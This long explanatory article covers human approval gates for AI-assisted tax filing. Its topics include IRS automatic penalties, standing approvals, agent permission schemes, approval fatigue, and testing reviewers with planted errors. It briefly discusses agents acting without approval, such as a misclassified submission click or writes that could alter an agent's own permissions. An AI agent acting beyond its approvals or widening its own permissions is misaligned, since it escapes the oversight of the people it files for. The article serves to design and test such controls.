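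The government published the draft in July 2026 and updated the policy material on 3 November, according to IBTimes UK's *UK HMRC Could Ask AI Platforms to Hand Over Taxpayer's Tax Chat*. The draft is not yet law and does not mention AI. Eastern Eye's *Your AI chatbot history could become part of a tax investigation* reports that Nimesh Shah of the accountancy firm Blick Rothenberg asked whether HMRC could obtain prompt histories, AI-generated working papers and the audit trails of AI agents. HMRC replied that it can only request information where it already has a lawful basis, and that it does not intend to go through everyone's use of language models.

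A firm with a good approval record could more easily answer a narrow request. It could explain the $700 of interest with the bank's corrected form and the signed version 3, and might not need to produce the agent's whole conversation with the client. But if the record shows that the accountant opened the return at 9:14:05 and signed it at 9:14:25, HMRC or the client could use those times as evidence that she did not review it.

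## When can approval be standing, silent or left out?

An accountant who signs a return after 20 seconds has probably checked very little. For some filings, the law requires no signature and relies on other safeguards.

### Prefilled returns that stand unless changed

In Norway, Denmark and Finland, the tax authority works out most employees' and pensioners' tax from data that employers, banks and others send it. If the taxpayer changes nothing by the deadline, the authority treats that silence as agreement and its figures stand, a rule called tacit acceptance. Sweden and Spain also prefill returns, but taxpayers who have to file must confirm the figures, even if they are all correct. People who run a business generally have to report more themselves.

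Tacit acceptance works well when the authority already has nearly all the information it needs, as it does for someone with one employer and one bank. It would work badly in the United States today. Goodman and colleagues estimate that the IRS could accurately prefill fewer than half of returns. Silence can also leave omissions uncorrected, such as the unclaimed deductions in Finland.

A software vendor can't copy this arrangement by treating its customers' silence as consent. When a Norwegian taxpayer does nothing, the tax authority relies on its own figures. If a vendor's program submitted a return because a customer hadn't replied, the authority would receive the program's figures as her signed statement and couldn't tell that she had never seen them.

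### What the IRS can change without asking first

US taxpayers have to sign their returns, but the IRS can later use its "math error" authority to fix arithmetic and certain other plain errors and charge the extra tax straight away. It typically sends several million math error notices a year, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate's *A Win for Taxpayers* (2025). The taxpayer then has 60 days to ask for a reversal. If she does, the IRS must reverse the charge and use its ordinary procedure, which lets her go to the US Tax Court before paying. If she misses the deadline, she usually has to pay first and then sue for a refund.

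This is level 7 on the ten-level scale, because the IRS acts first and informs the taxpayer afterwards. It suits errors that the IRS can identify from the return alone. If the taxpayer in the running example claimed $3,000 of student loan interest, the IRS could cut the deduction to the legal limit of $2,500 and charge her another $110.

The right to object is of little use if the notice doesn't explain the change. The National Taxpayer Advocate reports that some notices listed several possible errors without identifying the one that applied, and that others left out the 60-day limit. The IRS Math and Taxpayer Help Act, passed in late 2025, requires the IRS to name the line it changed, give the reason and state the last date for objecting. The notice must also show how the IRS calculated the adjustment, according to Spidell's *President signs MATH Act* (2025). The law takes effect on 1 December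 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *IRS Math and Taxpayer Help Act Aims to Modernize IRS Error Notices* (2025).

The unreported $640 of interest is different because nothing on the return looks wrong, so the IRS can find it only by comparing the return with the bank's report. The IRS's Automated Underreporter program does this and generates a CP2000 notice, which proposes a change and gives the taxpayer 30 days to respond. If she doesn't contest it, the system can automatically issue a notice of deficiency, the formal step before the IRS charges the tax. She then normally has 90 days to go to the Tax Court.

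A taxpayer who ignores both letters can therefore owe tax that no IRS employee has looked at. Robodebt also raised debts against people who didn't reply, but here the bank's figure covers the same period as the tax, and the taxpayer can go to court before she has to pay.

### Penalties that no supervisor approves

Section 6751(b) of the US tax code requires a supervisor to approve a penalty in writing before the IRS charges it. It exempts several named penalties, such as those for filing or paying late, and any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means".

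In *Walquist* (2019), the Tax Court applied this exemption to a penalty for understating tax. A computer program had proposed the penalty and issued the formal notice after the taxpayers failed to respond. The court held that no supervisor had to approve it, as Tax Notes' *Tax Court Upholds Deficiencies, Imposes Frivolous Argument Penalty* reports. But the program had calculated the wrong amounts, $13,832 of extra tax and a penalty of $2,766. According to Procedurally Taxing's *Some facts about the Walquist case along with some nuance*, IRS lawyers reduced these to $12,220 and $2,444 after the taxpayers went to court. The penalty was 20% of the tax both times, so the program's error was in the tax figure.

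A penalty can also depend on someone's state of mind. Procedurally Taxing's *When Is A Penalty Automatically Calculated Through Electronic Means?* discusses whether a program can ever "calculate" negligence. The Tax Court went further in an opinion published in Tax Notes' *No Approval Required for Automatically Calculated Penalty*. It exempted from the approval requirement a section 6721(e) penalty for intentional disregard of the duty to file certain reports. The taxpayer had not answered the IRS's letter, so the program imposed the penalty without human involvement, much as Michigan's system did with fraud.

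The IRS's current regulations, *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024), apply to penalties charged since 23 December 2024. A penalty counts as automatic if an IRS program generates the notice that proposes it. It stops being automatic if the taxpayer challenges the penalty or the underlying tax and an IRS employee considers the response before the IRS charges the penalty. A request for more time does not count as a challenge.

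If the taxpayer objects but nobody at the IRS reads her letter, the penalty remains automatic and needs no approval. A commenter raised this problem, and the IRS replied that its policy of giving evidence full and fair consideration should prevent it. The IRS also argued that if no employee had proposed the penalty, there was no supervisor to approve it. The second argument follows the wording of the law, but it means the IRS can avoid supervisory approval by not reading the taxpayer's objection.

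The approval rule arose from a concern that employees might threaten penalties as a bargaining tactic, which helps explain the exemption. A program that sends everyone the same notice isn't bargaining, but it can still start from a wrong figure, and an article in Tax Notes warns that *Walquist* could harm many poor taxpayers. Designers of a filing system should work out what the approval was meant to prevent before they copy this exemption.

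### Five conditions for lighter approval

These cases suggest five conditions for doing without a separate decision on each correction:

- a fixed rule determines the result;
- the data come from a source with direct knowledge;
- the amount is small;
- the change is easy to reverse;
- the person affected receives a clear notice in time to object.

The table applies them to the two changes in the running example and to a formatting error, in which the tax authority's computers reject the return because the street address contains a full stop.

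| Condition | $640 of savings interest | $2,000 loan deduction | Full stop in the address |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rule | Yes | Only after someone establishes who signed the contract | Yes |
| Authoritative data | The bank's own figure | Payments only, no contract | The authority's published format |
| Small amount | $140.80 of tax | $440 of tax | No effect on tax |
| Easy to reverse | Needs another amendment | Needs another amendment and repayment | Can be corrected if rejected again |
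| Notice in time to object | Possible | Possible, but she may not know why the contract matters | A copy afterwards is enough |
| Suitable approval | A quick check alongside similar items | A separate question | Standing approval |

The loan deduction could move into the first column if the lender reported the borrower's name as well as the interest. The software could then compare that name with the taxpayer's instead of asking her. Better data can therefore reduce the need for approval even if the software's reasoning doesn't improve.

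The cheaper an error is to undo, the more often proposals must be wrong for review to pay for itself. In the earlier example, undoing an error cost $250, and a $10 review paid for itself if 5% of proposals were wrong and the reviewer caught 80% of those. If undoing an error cost $25, half of the proposals would have to be wrong.

But small amounts can add up. A program that made the same $13 mistake on 10,000 returns would cost taxpayers $130,000 in total, although each of them might think the loss too small to question. A vendor should therefore limit the total value and number of changes sent without individual approval, as well as the size of each one.

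Even when these conditions are met, a standing approval can replace a second review only where the law doesn't require a new attestation. The $640 exceeds the IRS's limits for changes after signing, so an accounting firm that found it after the taxpayer signed would need a new signature, even though the bank's figure is reliable.

### A standing approval for formatting errors

The submission lock rejects any change after approval, even the removal of a full stop. A standing approval can make a narrow exception by permitting a defined class of corrections in advance.

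When the taxpayer signs her return, she could also sign a permission for the submission service to remove forbidden punctuation from her address if the authority rejects it. The service, rather than the drafting agent, would make the change. It would compare the old and new versions field by field to confirm that nothing else differed, then send the return and give her a copy. The record would show that she approved the original return and the rule for repairing it, not the new file.

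The permission should list the exact fields and changes it covers, and should never cover changes to a bank account number. Permission to fix "technical errors" would be too broad, because a rejection for a mismatched name or taxpayer number might look technical but mean that the return identifies the wrong person.

Standing approval should also expire, for example when the authority accepts the return. Wang and colleagues point out that each "always allow" click in an agent product expands what the agent may do, either permanently or, in some products, for the rest of the session. A taxpayer who clicked it a few times each year could eventually hand over to the agent most of the decisions she meant to keep.

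### How agent designs decide when to ask

Designers of general-purpose AI agents also have to decide which actions need a person's approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common solution. The system first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends everything else to a person. The lists depend on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone can undo it. The system must ask often enough to prevent harm, but not so often that it causes approval fatigue.

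*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this built at Microsoft for an agent that uses a web browser and edits files. The developer labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The agent has to ask the user before an action that is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, but goes ahead with one that never is, such as scrolling down a page. If the label is "maybe", as for clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask.

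That last category is a problem for filings because it includes clicking the button that submits a tax return. If the model misclassified that click, the return would go out without approval. Software that prepares filings should always classify submission as irreversible, whether the agent clicks a button, uploads a file or calls an API.

Deciding by type of action also has a limit, because it doesn't identify doubtful items. Drafting the loan deduction is as reversible as drafting the interest, so the guard would let the agent do both without approval. It would then request approval once, before submission, without showing the approver which item is doubtful. Filing software therefore needs a separate rule, based on the evidence for each correction, for deciding which items the approver must check closely.

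An automated check can attach duties to its answer as well as saying yes, no or ask. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, by Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) at the company SuperAgentX AI, proposes a policy engine that returns a decision together with duties, such as notifying someone or keeping a record. For the formatting repair, the service can allow the change on condition that it sends the taxpayer a copy.

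*Guarded Commits* (2026) adds the option of reusing an earlier decision, but warns that a system may treat two different situations as the same. Suppose the taxpayer confirms that she signed one student loan contract, then starts paying another loan from the same lender the following year. If the software stores her answer under the lender's name, it will wrongly apply that answer to the second loan.

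*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployment for scientists in which agents write and run large computations on shared research computers. The agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because such a change could alter their own permissions. They must also ask before submitting any computation, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

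Thareja and colleagues have not moved any class of action to "autopilot", the level at which an agent acts without confirmation, because they first want evidence that it can do so reliably without human correction. After a failed computation, the system waits until the user has run it again and then asks whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. They had not yet collected any answers to evaluate, and so far most users have been the system's developers and collaborators who already knew the underlying software. Nobody has yet tested this cautious design against a less cautious one.

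The same division suits tax software well. An agent can read documents and revise a draft any number of times, but each submission needs a decision. Giving the agent more autonomy would also require similar evidence, because a firm needs to know whether the corrections were right, and a record of approvals doesn't establish that.

### Automating whatever users always approve

Some systems use the approval record to decide what to automate. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), a program that carries out research projects, pauses more often at stages that the researcher often overrides and goes ahead without asking at stages with consistently high approval rates. This reduces interruptions that may seem pointless, such as asking an accountant about the next matched interest figure after she has approved 500 in a row.

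But approval fatigue also produces a high approval rate, so a system that stops asking for approval once the rate is high will stop sooner for a reviewer who checks less carefully.

Even a careful reviewer can leave a misleading record. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of someone who corrects every database query before approving it. The approval rate is 100%, but every query the agent proposed was wrong. Counting only proposals approved without changes avoids this mistake. The record should also include abandoned proposals, because otherwise those failures are not counted.

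A long run of approvals also proves less than it seems to. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a rule that automates a type of action only after a set number of approvals in a row, with any rejection resetting the count to zero. It calculates the expected number of approvals needed as

(1 − *p*^*N*) / ((1 − *p*) × *p*^*N*),

where *N* is the required run and *p* is the chance that a proposal passes review. If the failure rate is exactly at the tolerated limit, changes to documentation need 202 approvals and changes to important program code need 965.

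Those figures match tolerated failure rates of 10% and 2%, with required runs of 29 and 149. The first run is 29 because, if 10% of proposals were wrong and the reviewer caught every error, she would approve 29 in a row less than 5% of the time. A tolerance of 0.5% would be more reasonable for a tax return, but it requires a run of 598 and about 3,800 approvals. A large firm might reach that for matched interest figures, but a taxpayer who files once a year never will.

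The calculation also assumes that the reviewer notices errors. Suppose 20% of proposals are wrong because of missing facts, but she notices only one in ten of those. She then rejects 2% of all proposals and has about a 56% chance of approving 29 in a row, so the software would probably pass a test meant to keep its error rate below 10%.

Approval history is still useful for finding candidates for automation. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) looks for a falling correction rate, but also requires a person to authorise each increase in an agent's autonomy. The system automatically reduces autonomy if corrections rise too far. An accounting firm could also require someone to check a sample of the approved items against the source documents first. It should do this separately for each class, since accuracy on interest figures is no evidence of accuracy on loans.

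### When two people should approve

Some submissions need a second approver to prevent conflicts of interest. A second approver also makes sense for a very large change, such as the $3 million repair bill, and for any new or wider standing approval, because one mistake in a standing approval can affect every filing it covers.

The second person has to be able to find errors that the first one missed. If each independently catches half of the errors, together they catch 75%. If the second merely trusts the first, they still catch only 50%, and each may feel safer because the other has signed. Giving them different tasks can help. For example, with a large tax refund, one person could check the calculation while the other phones the client to confirm the bank account.

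The IRS penalty rules are a useful guide to who should give approval. They define the "immediate supervisor" as anyone responsible for reviewing the employee's penalty proposal, regardless of title. This is sensible because the manager who runs an audit may know less about the penalty than the colleague assigned to review it. A firm should likewise choose an approver who knows the issue over the most senior person available.

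The rules are weaker on timing. In one IRS example, a supervisor's approval is valid even though the taxpayer has already agreed to the penalty and signed the report. Approval at that point can stop a wrong penalty from being charged, but it can't protect the taxpayer from being pressured into agreeing. For a filing, both people should approve before submission, while either can still stop it.

### When nobody answers before the deadline

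Software shouldn't treat silence as approval just because a deadline is close, but missing the deadline can be expensive. On a US individual income tax return, the penalty for filing late is generally 5% of the unpaid tax for each month or part of a month the return is late, up to 25%. Someone who owes $3,000 and files a week late could pay a $150 penalty.

The running example is much less urgent. The taxpayer has already filed her original return, so if only the interest needs correcting, waiting mainly adds interest on the $140.80 she owes, about 82 cents a month at an assumed annual rate of 7%. The software can keep reminding her while she looks for the loan contract. A filing system should calculate the cost of waiting before setting how persistently it reminds an approver.

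| Response | When it helps | Cost or risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remind the approver | She may have missed the message | Frequent reminders add to approval fatigue |
| Escalate to someone else | Another person has the authority and the facts | A deputy may sign without knowing the answer |
| Seek an extension | The authority allows one | The tax may still be due on the original date |
| Submit the last approved version | It is complete, and nothing has shown it to be wrong | It may need an amendment later |

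Reminders should start early and state what is missing and what happens if the approver doesn't reply. "Please tell us by Friday who signed the loan contract" is more useful than a third message saying that the return awaits approval.

Escalation works better for firms than for individuals. If an accountant is ill, a colleague can review the return and sign for the firm. But the taxpayer usually has to sign for herself, and her accountant can't supply her answer about the loan. A company can name a deputy in advance, except where the law requires a particular officer to sign, as with the chief financial officer's certification.

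An extension is often the best choice, and the request for one is a good candidate for standing approval. In the United States, individuals can get an automatic six-month extension to file an original return. The taxpayer estimates her tax on the request but doesn't attest to the finished return, and she can still file by the original deadline. The software should tell her clearly that the extension doesn't give her more time to pay.

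The system must also request the extension for the right filer. In the U.S. Tax Court's *152 TC No 8*, a company had to pay a late-filing penalty even though its shareholders had obtained an extension for their own returns and filed them on time.

Submitting the last approved version is reasonable only if nothing has since cast doubt on it. Suppose the taxpayer approves an original return in early April, and a week later the software finds the student loan payments and proposes the $2,000 deduction. If she doesn't answer before the deadline, the firm can submit the version she approved. She may have to wait for the $440, but she can normally still claim it in an amendment if she is entitled to it.

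But if new evidence of unreported income arrives, such as the bank's corrected form, the firm can't properly submit the version she approved earlier. It should seek an extension and keep trying to reach her. If no extension is available, she may have to pay a late-filing penalty, but paying the estimated tax by the due date will keep the penalty small.

The software could have standing approval to ask for more time to answer a CP2000 notice, because the request makes no claim about the taxpayer's income. But the penalty rules don't treat such a request as a challenge, so it wouldn't by itself lead a supervisor to review the penalty. The taxpayer still has to say why the proposed change is wrong, and the software should remind her before the extra time runs out.

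## How can an organisation test whether its gate works?

An accounting firm can have a sound submission lock and a clear review screen, yet its staff may still approve every return within seconds. Auditors of company accounts face a similar problem with controls such as a manager's monthly review of the books. *AS 2201*, a standard set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), requires auditors of US public companies to test both the design of a control and its operation.

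A control is well designed if competent people with the right authority would prevent or detect material errors by following it as written, and it operates effectively if they do follow it. A review screen that shows only the $299 refund is badly designed, because even a careful accountant could not see the problem with the student loan. A screen that asks who signed the loan contract is better designed, but it does not operate effectively if the accountant guesses the answer to get through her 80 returns.

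### Testing the design and the lock

Auditors usually test design with a walkthrough. They follow one transaction from start to finish, using the same documents and software as the staff, and ask the staff what they do at each step. A firm could follow the amended return from the bank data to the authority's reply and ask the accountant what she does when a client hasn't answered the loan question.

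A programmer should also try to get past the submission lock, with a dummy receiver in place of the tax authority. She can send a return with no approval, an expired approval, a figure changed after signing or a one-time number that the service has already used. The lock should block every attempt. If one gets through, the firm should stop automated submission until it has fixed the fault, because the software will probably fail the same way again. The firm should repeat these tests after every update.

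Reviewers need a different standard, since even good ones miss some errors. The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without working perfectly every time. The firm needs to estimate how often human review fails.

### What the usual measures can show

The PCAOB ranks the evidence that a control operates, from weakest to strongest: asking people about it, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US body for public company auditors, advises that a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review was effective. Auditors should look at how the reviewer found and investigated significant differences. They have often tested management reviews inadequately, and PCAOB (2013) included this testing in an alert about frequent deficiencies in audits of internal control.

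The audit record supplies most of the data for five measures.

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval rate | A sudden change that someone should investigate | Whether the approved proposals were right |
| Edit rate | Which proposals reviewers correct | Errors that nobody noticed |
| Time per review | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the documents | Whether a long review was careful |
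| Errors found after filing | Real mistakes that got through | Mistakes that nobody has discovered |
| Planted errors caught | The share of known errors that reviewers detect | How they do on kinds of error that nobody planted |

A 98% approval rate is compatible with careful review if 98% of proposals are right. In *A Risk Framework for the Use of AI in Tax Administration* (2026), Danny Werfel, who led the IRS from March 2023 to January 2025, recommends a mandatory review of any preparer who overrides fewer than 5% of the AI's suggestions, because he sees such a low rate as a sign of rubber-stamping. But the same framework lets a firm use AI-suggested deductions only after tests put the tool's error rate at 2% or less. A preparer who caught every error and changed nothing else would override about 2% of suggestions, and the rule would flag her unless she also rejected some good ones.

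ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* suggests comparing the override rate with a baseline from the first weeks of use, when reviewers were more alert. This comparison helps, although a lower rate may also mean that the software has improved. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wants organisations to identify reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

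Edit rates have the same ambiguity. If reviewers corrected 10% of proposals in February and 4% in March, the software may have improved, or the reviewers may have grown tired and missed more errors. The firm should at least count changes to figures separately from changes to wording.

Average review times can mislead too. Ten returns average 20 minutes each if nine take one minute and the tenth stays open on a screen for more than three hours. An organisation can learn more by checking whether returns with several rental properties take longer to review than returns with one wage statement. If they all take about the same time, the reviewer probably isn't reading the documents.

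Errors found after filing come to light late and give a skewed picture. The IRS can compare the $640 of interest with the bank's report, but it doesn't have the loan contract, and a client who paid too much may never find out. The firm can learn more by having a second accountant review a random sample of approved returns without seeing the first one's notes. If she finds no errors in a sample as small as 50 returns, though, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

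### Planted errors and airport baggage

The most direct way to measure how well reviewers detect errors is to put known errors in their queue and count how many they catch. The ICO's *Human review* lists a similar method, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, as an option for testing people who check automated decisions.

Airports have tested screeners for years with threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger explain that the screener sees a message after detecting or missing a planted item, or raising an alarm when none was planted. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the idea to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors, which predates airport screening.

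The best evidence on how well planted images measure screeners' performance comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). They analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The system planted an image in 2.9% of bags. The airport also ran nearly 1,200 covert tests with real prohibited items in baggage, and screeners found 79% of the items.

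Screeners who detected more planted images also did better in the covert tests, so the planted images measured a relevant skill. But screeners detected a higher share of planted images than of real objects. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who scores 90% on planted images to find 90% of real threats. One likely reason for the difference is that some planted images look artificial (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*). Scores at the airport also rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the stored images.

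A firm can reduce both problems by planting errors that its reviewers corrected in earlier seasons and replacing them regularly. The planted errors should include missing facts as well as wrong figures. For example, the firm could take an old return whose file contains a loan contract in the father's name, and draft a deduction for the daughter. The reviewer catches the error if she either opens the contract and removes the deduction, or asks who signed the contract.

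The test errors should appear as the software's own proposals. Monash University's *AI blind spot* reports an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI, rather than a person, had given it. An accountant might likewise check a colleague's figure more critically than the software's.

The queue should also contain some proposals the firm knows are correct, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error but also block every good correction. The airport's system could not measure false alarms properly, so Buser and colleagues had to leave them out.

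Reviewers should know, as the screeners did, that some errors are planted, but not where or when. A separate test session with a few dozen old returns is easier to organise, but it shows what reviewers can find when they know they are being tested. They may find less in the ordinary queue.

### Keeping planted errors out of real filings

An error planted to test the gate must never reach the tax authority, so the submission service should send only versions on its own list of real filing packages. A separate test program creates the altered return and shows it on the normal review screen, but it has no filing credentials and cannot add anything to that list. Marking the altered return "test" is a weak safeguard, because a software fault could remove the mark. The service would refuse to send an unlisted return whether or not it was marked.

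The test should also end before the attestation. Otherwise the firm would be asking an accountant to declare, under penalty of perjury, that a return it had falsified was correct. When she approves, edits or rejects the planted item, the program shows her that it was a test and opens the real return. If she presses "ask the client", the program counts that as a catch and holds back the message, so the client isn't asked about a loan that doesn't exist.

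The reviewer then has to check the real return from the beginning. Airport screeners likewise examine the bag again without the planted item, because a bag with a fake knife could also contain a real one.

Planted errors are a better test for accountants than for taxpayers, because someone who files once a year could remember the false figure and believe it. A vendor that wants to test the screens taxpayers use can instead pay people to review invented returns.

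### What 48 out of 60 means

Suppose a firm plants errors in 3% of its 2,000 returns, which gives 60 tests, and reviewers catch 48. Their catch rate is 80%, but another 60 errors would probably give a slightly different result. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, estimates the range of true catch rates that fit the result:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

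where *p* is the observed rate (0.8), *n* is the number of tests (60) and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The range runs from about 68% to 88%. With 192 catches out of 240, the rate would still be 80%, but the range would narrow to between 74% and 85%.

The firm can use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors got through. If reviewers caught 80% of the planted errors and also corrected 40 real errors that season, there were about 50 real errors in total, and reviewers missed about 10. At the ends of the catch rate's range, they missed about 5 or about 19. This assumes that the planted errors were as hard to find as the real ones. If the planted errors were easier to find, as at the airport, reviewers missed more real errors than estimated.

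The firm should also calculate the catch rate for each kind of error. Suppose reviewers caught 39 of the 40 planted errors that were wrong figures, but only 9 of the 20 that were missing facts. The catch rate for missing facts is then 45%, and even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval (26% to 66%) is poor.

Sixty tests are far too few for judging individuals. If six accountants each saw ten planted errors, one who caught eight could have a true catch rate from 49% to 94%. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener gave scores just reliable enough for a first indication. Scores used to impose consequences, such as compulsory retraining, needed more than 200 on average. An accountant who reviews 300 returns a season would see about nine planted errors, so the firm should use the results to judge its review process, not to rank its staff.

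### Control dilution

A good result also goes out of date when the workload changes. *A risk framework for AI use in tax administration and preparation*, the Tax Adviser article in which Werfel introduced his framework, uses the term "control dilution" for what happens when AI speeds up preparation, so that more returns reach the reviewers and each gets less scrutiny, although the written review procedure stays the same.

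A firm that spends 20 minutes reviewing each of 2,000 returns needs about 667 hours. If it uses AI to prepare 10,000 returns and keeps the same review hours, each return gets 4 minutes. The written policy still requires a CPA to review and sign every return, and every return is signed, so inspecting the signatures would not reveal the shorter reviews.

Keeping reviews at 20 minutes each would take about 3,333 hours, or ten reviewers instead of two, each working 33 hours a week over a ten-week season. A better screen could reduce the hours needed. If 8,000 of the returns were simple enough to review properly in 8 minutes, and the rest still took 20, the total would be about 1,733 hours, still 2.6 times the original amount.

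The PCAOB lists changes in the volume of transactions among the factors that make a control riskier, so planted-error results from a quiet January are poor evidence of how well the gate works in late March. The firm should plant errors throughout the season, including late in long review sessions. CASRA (2018), a Swiss airport security research centre, cites a study in which screeners' detection of planted images fell after only ten minutes when the workload was high.

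Werfel's remedies include workload limits, spot checks that increase with volume, and sign-offs that require real analysis. He also wants firms to phase in AI, starting with research and document summaries, then suggested deductions, then drafted returns. Each step would depend on test results rather than a fixed date.

### Acting on the results

The partners should decide before the season which results will make them act, because turning away clients in March will look expensive. Thresholds also have to suit the number of returns checked. Werfel would suspend a tool whose error rate exceeds 2% in any 30-day window. If a firm checks 50 returns a month, two errors would trigger a suspension, so a tool with a true error rate of 1% would be suspended by chance in about 9% of months.

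Firms can act on weaker evidence when an unnecessary response would do little harm. If reviewers catch 48 of 60 planted errors one month and 42 the next, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The firm can still slow intake for a week and plant more errors to check whether the drop is real. The PCAOB also asks for less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works.

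If reviewers catch fewer errors of every kind as volume rises, they probably need more time. The firm can slow intake to match its capacity, which is its review hours divided by the time a proper review takes. If it has 1,000 review hours and each return takes 20 minutes, it can accept 3,000 returns. Otherwise it has to add reviewers, and each new reviewer should pass a planted-error test before approving returns alone.

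More time won't help much if reviewers miss the same kind of error even in quiet weeks. A firm that catches only 9 of 20 missing facts should narrow what the software may propose. It could, for instance, bar the software from proposing a student loan deduction until the client has said who signed the contract. Werfel recommends that if an authority disallows a position the software suggested, the firm review all similar positions from the previous 12 months, since the software may have repeated the mistake for other clients.

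A standing approval needs a stricter rule because nobody reviews each correction before it goes out. Suppose a spot check finds that a service allowed to remove punctuation from addresses has also deleted an apartment number. The firm should withdraw the permission that day and check every filing sent under it. A person should then approve each correction until someone has found the cause and repeated the tests.
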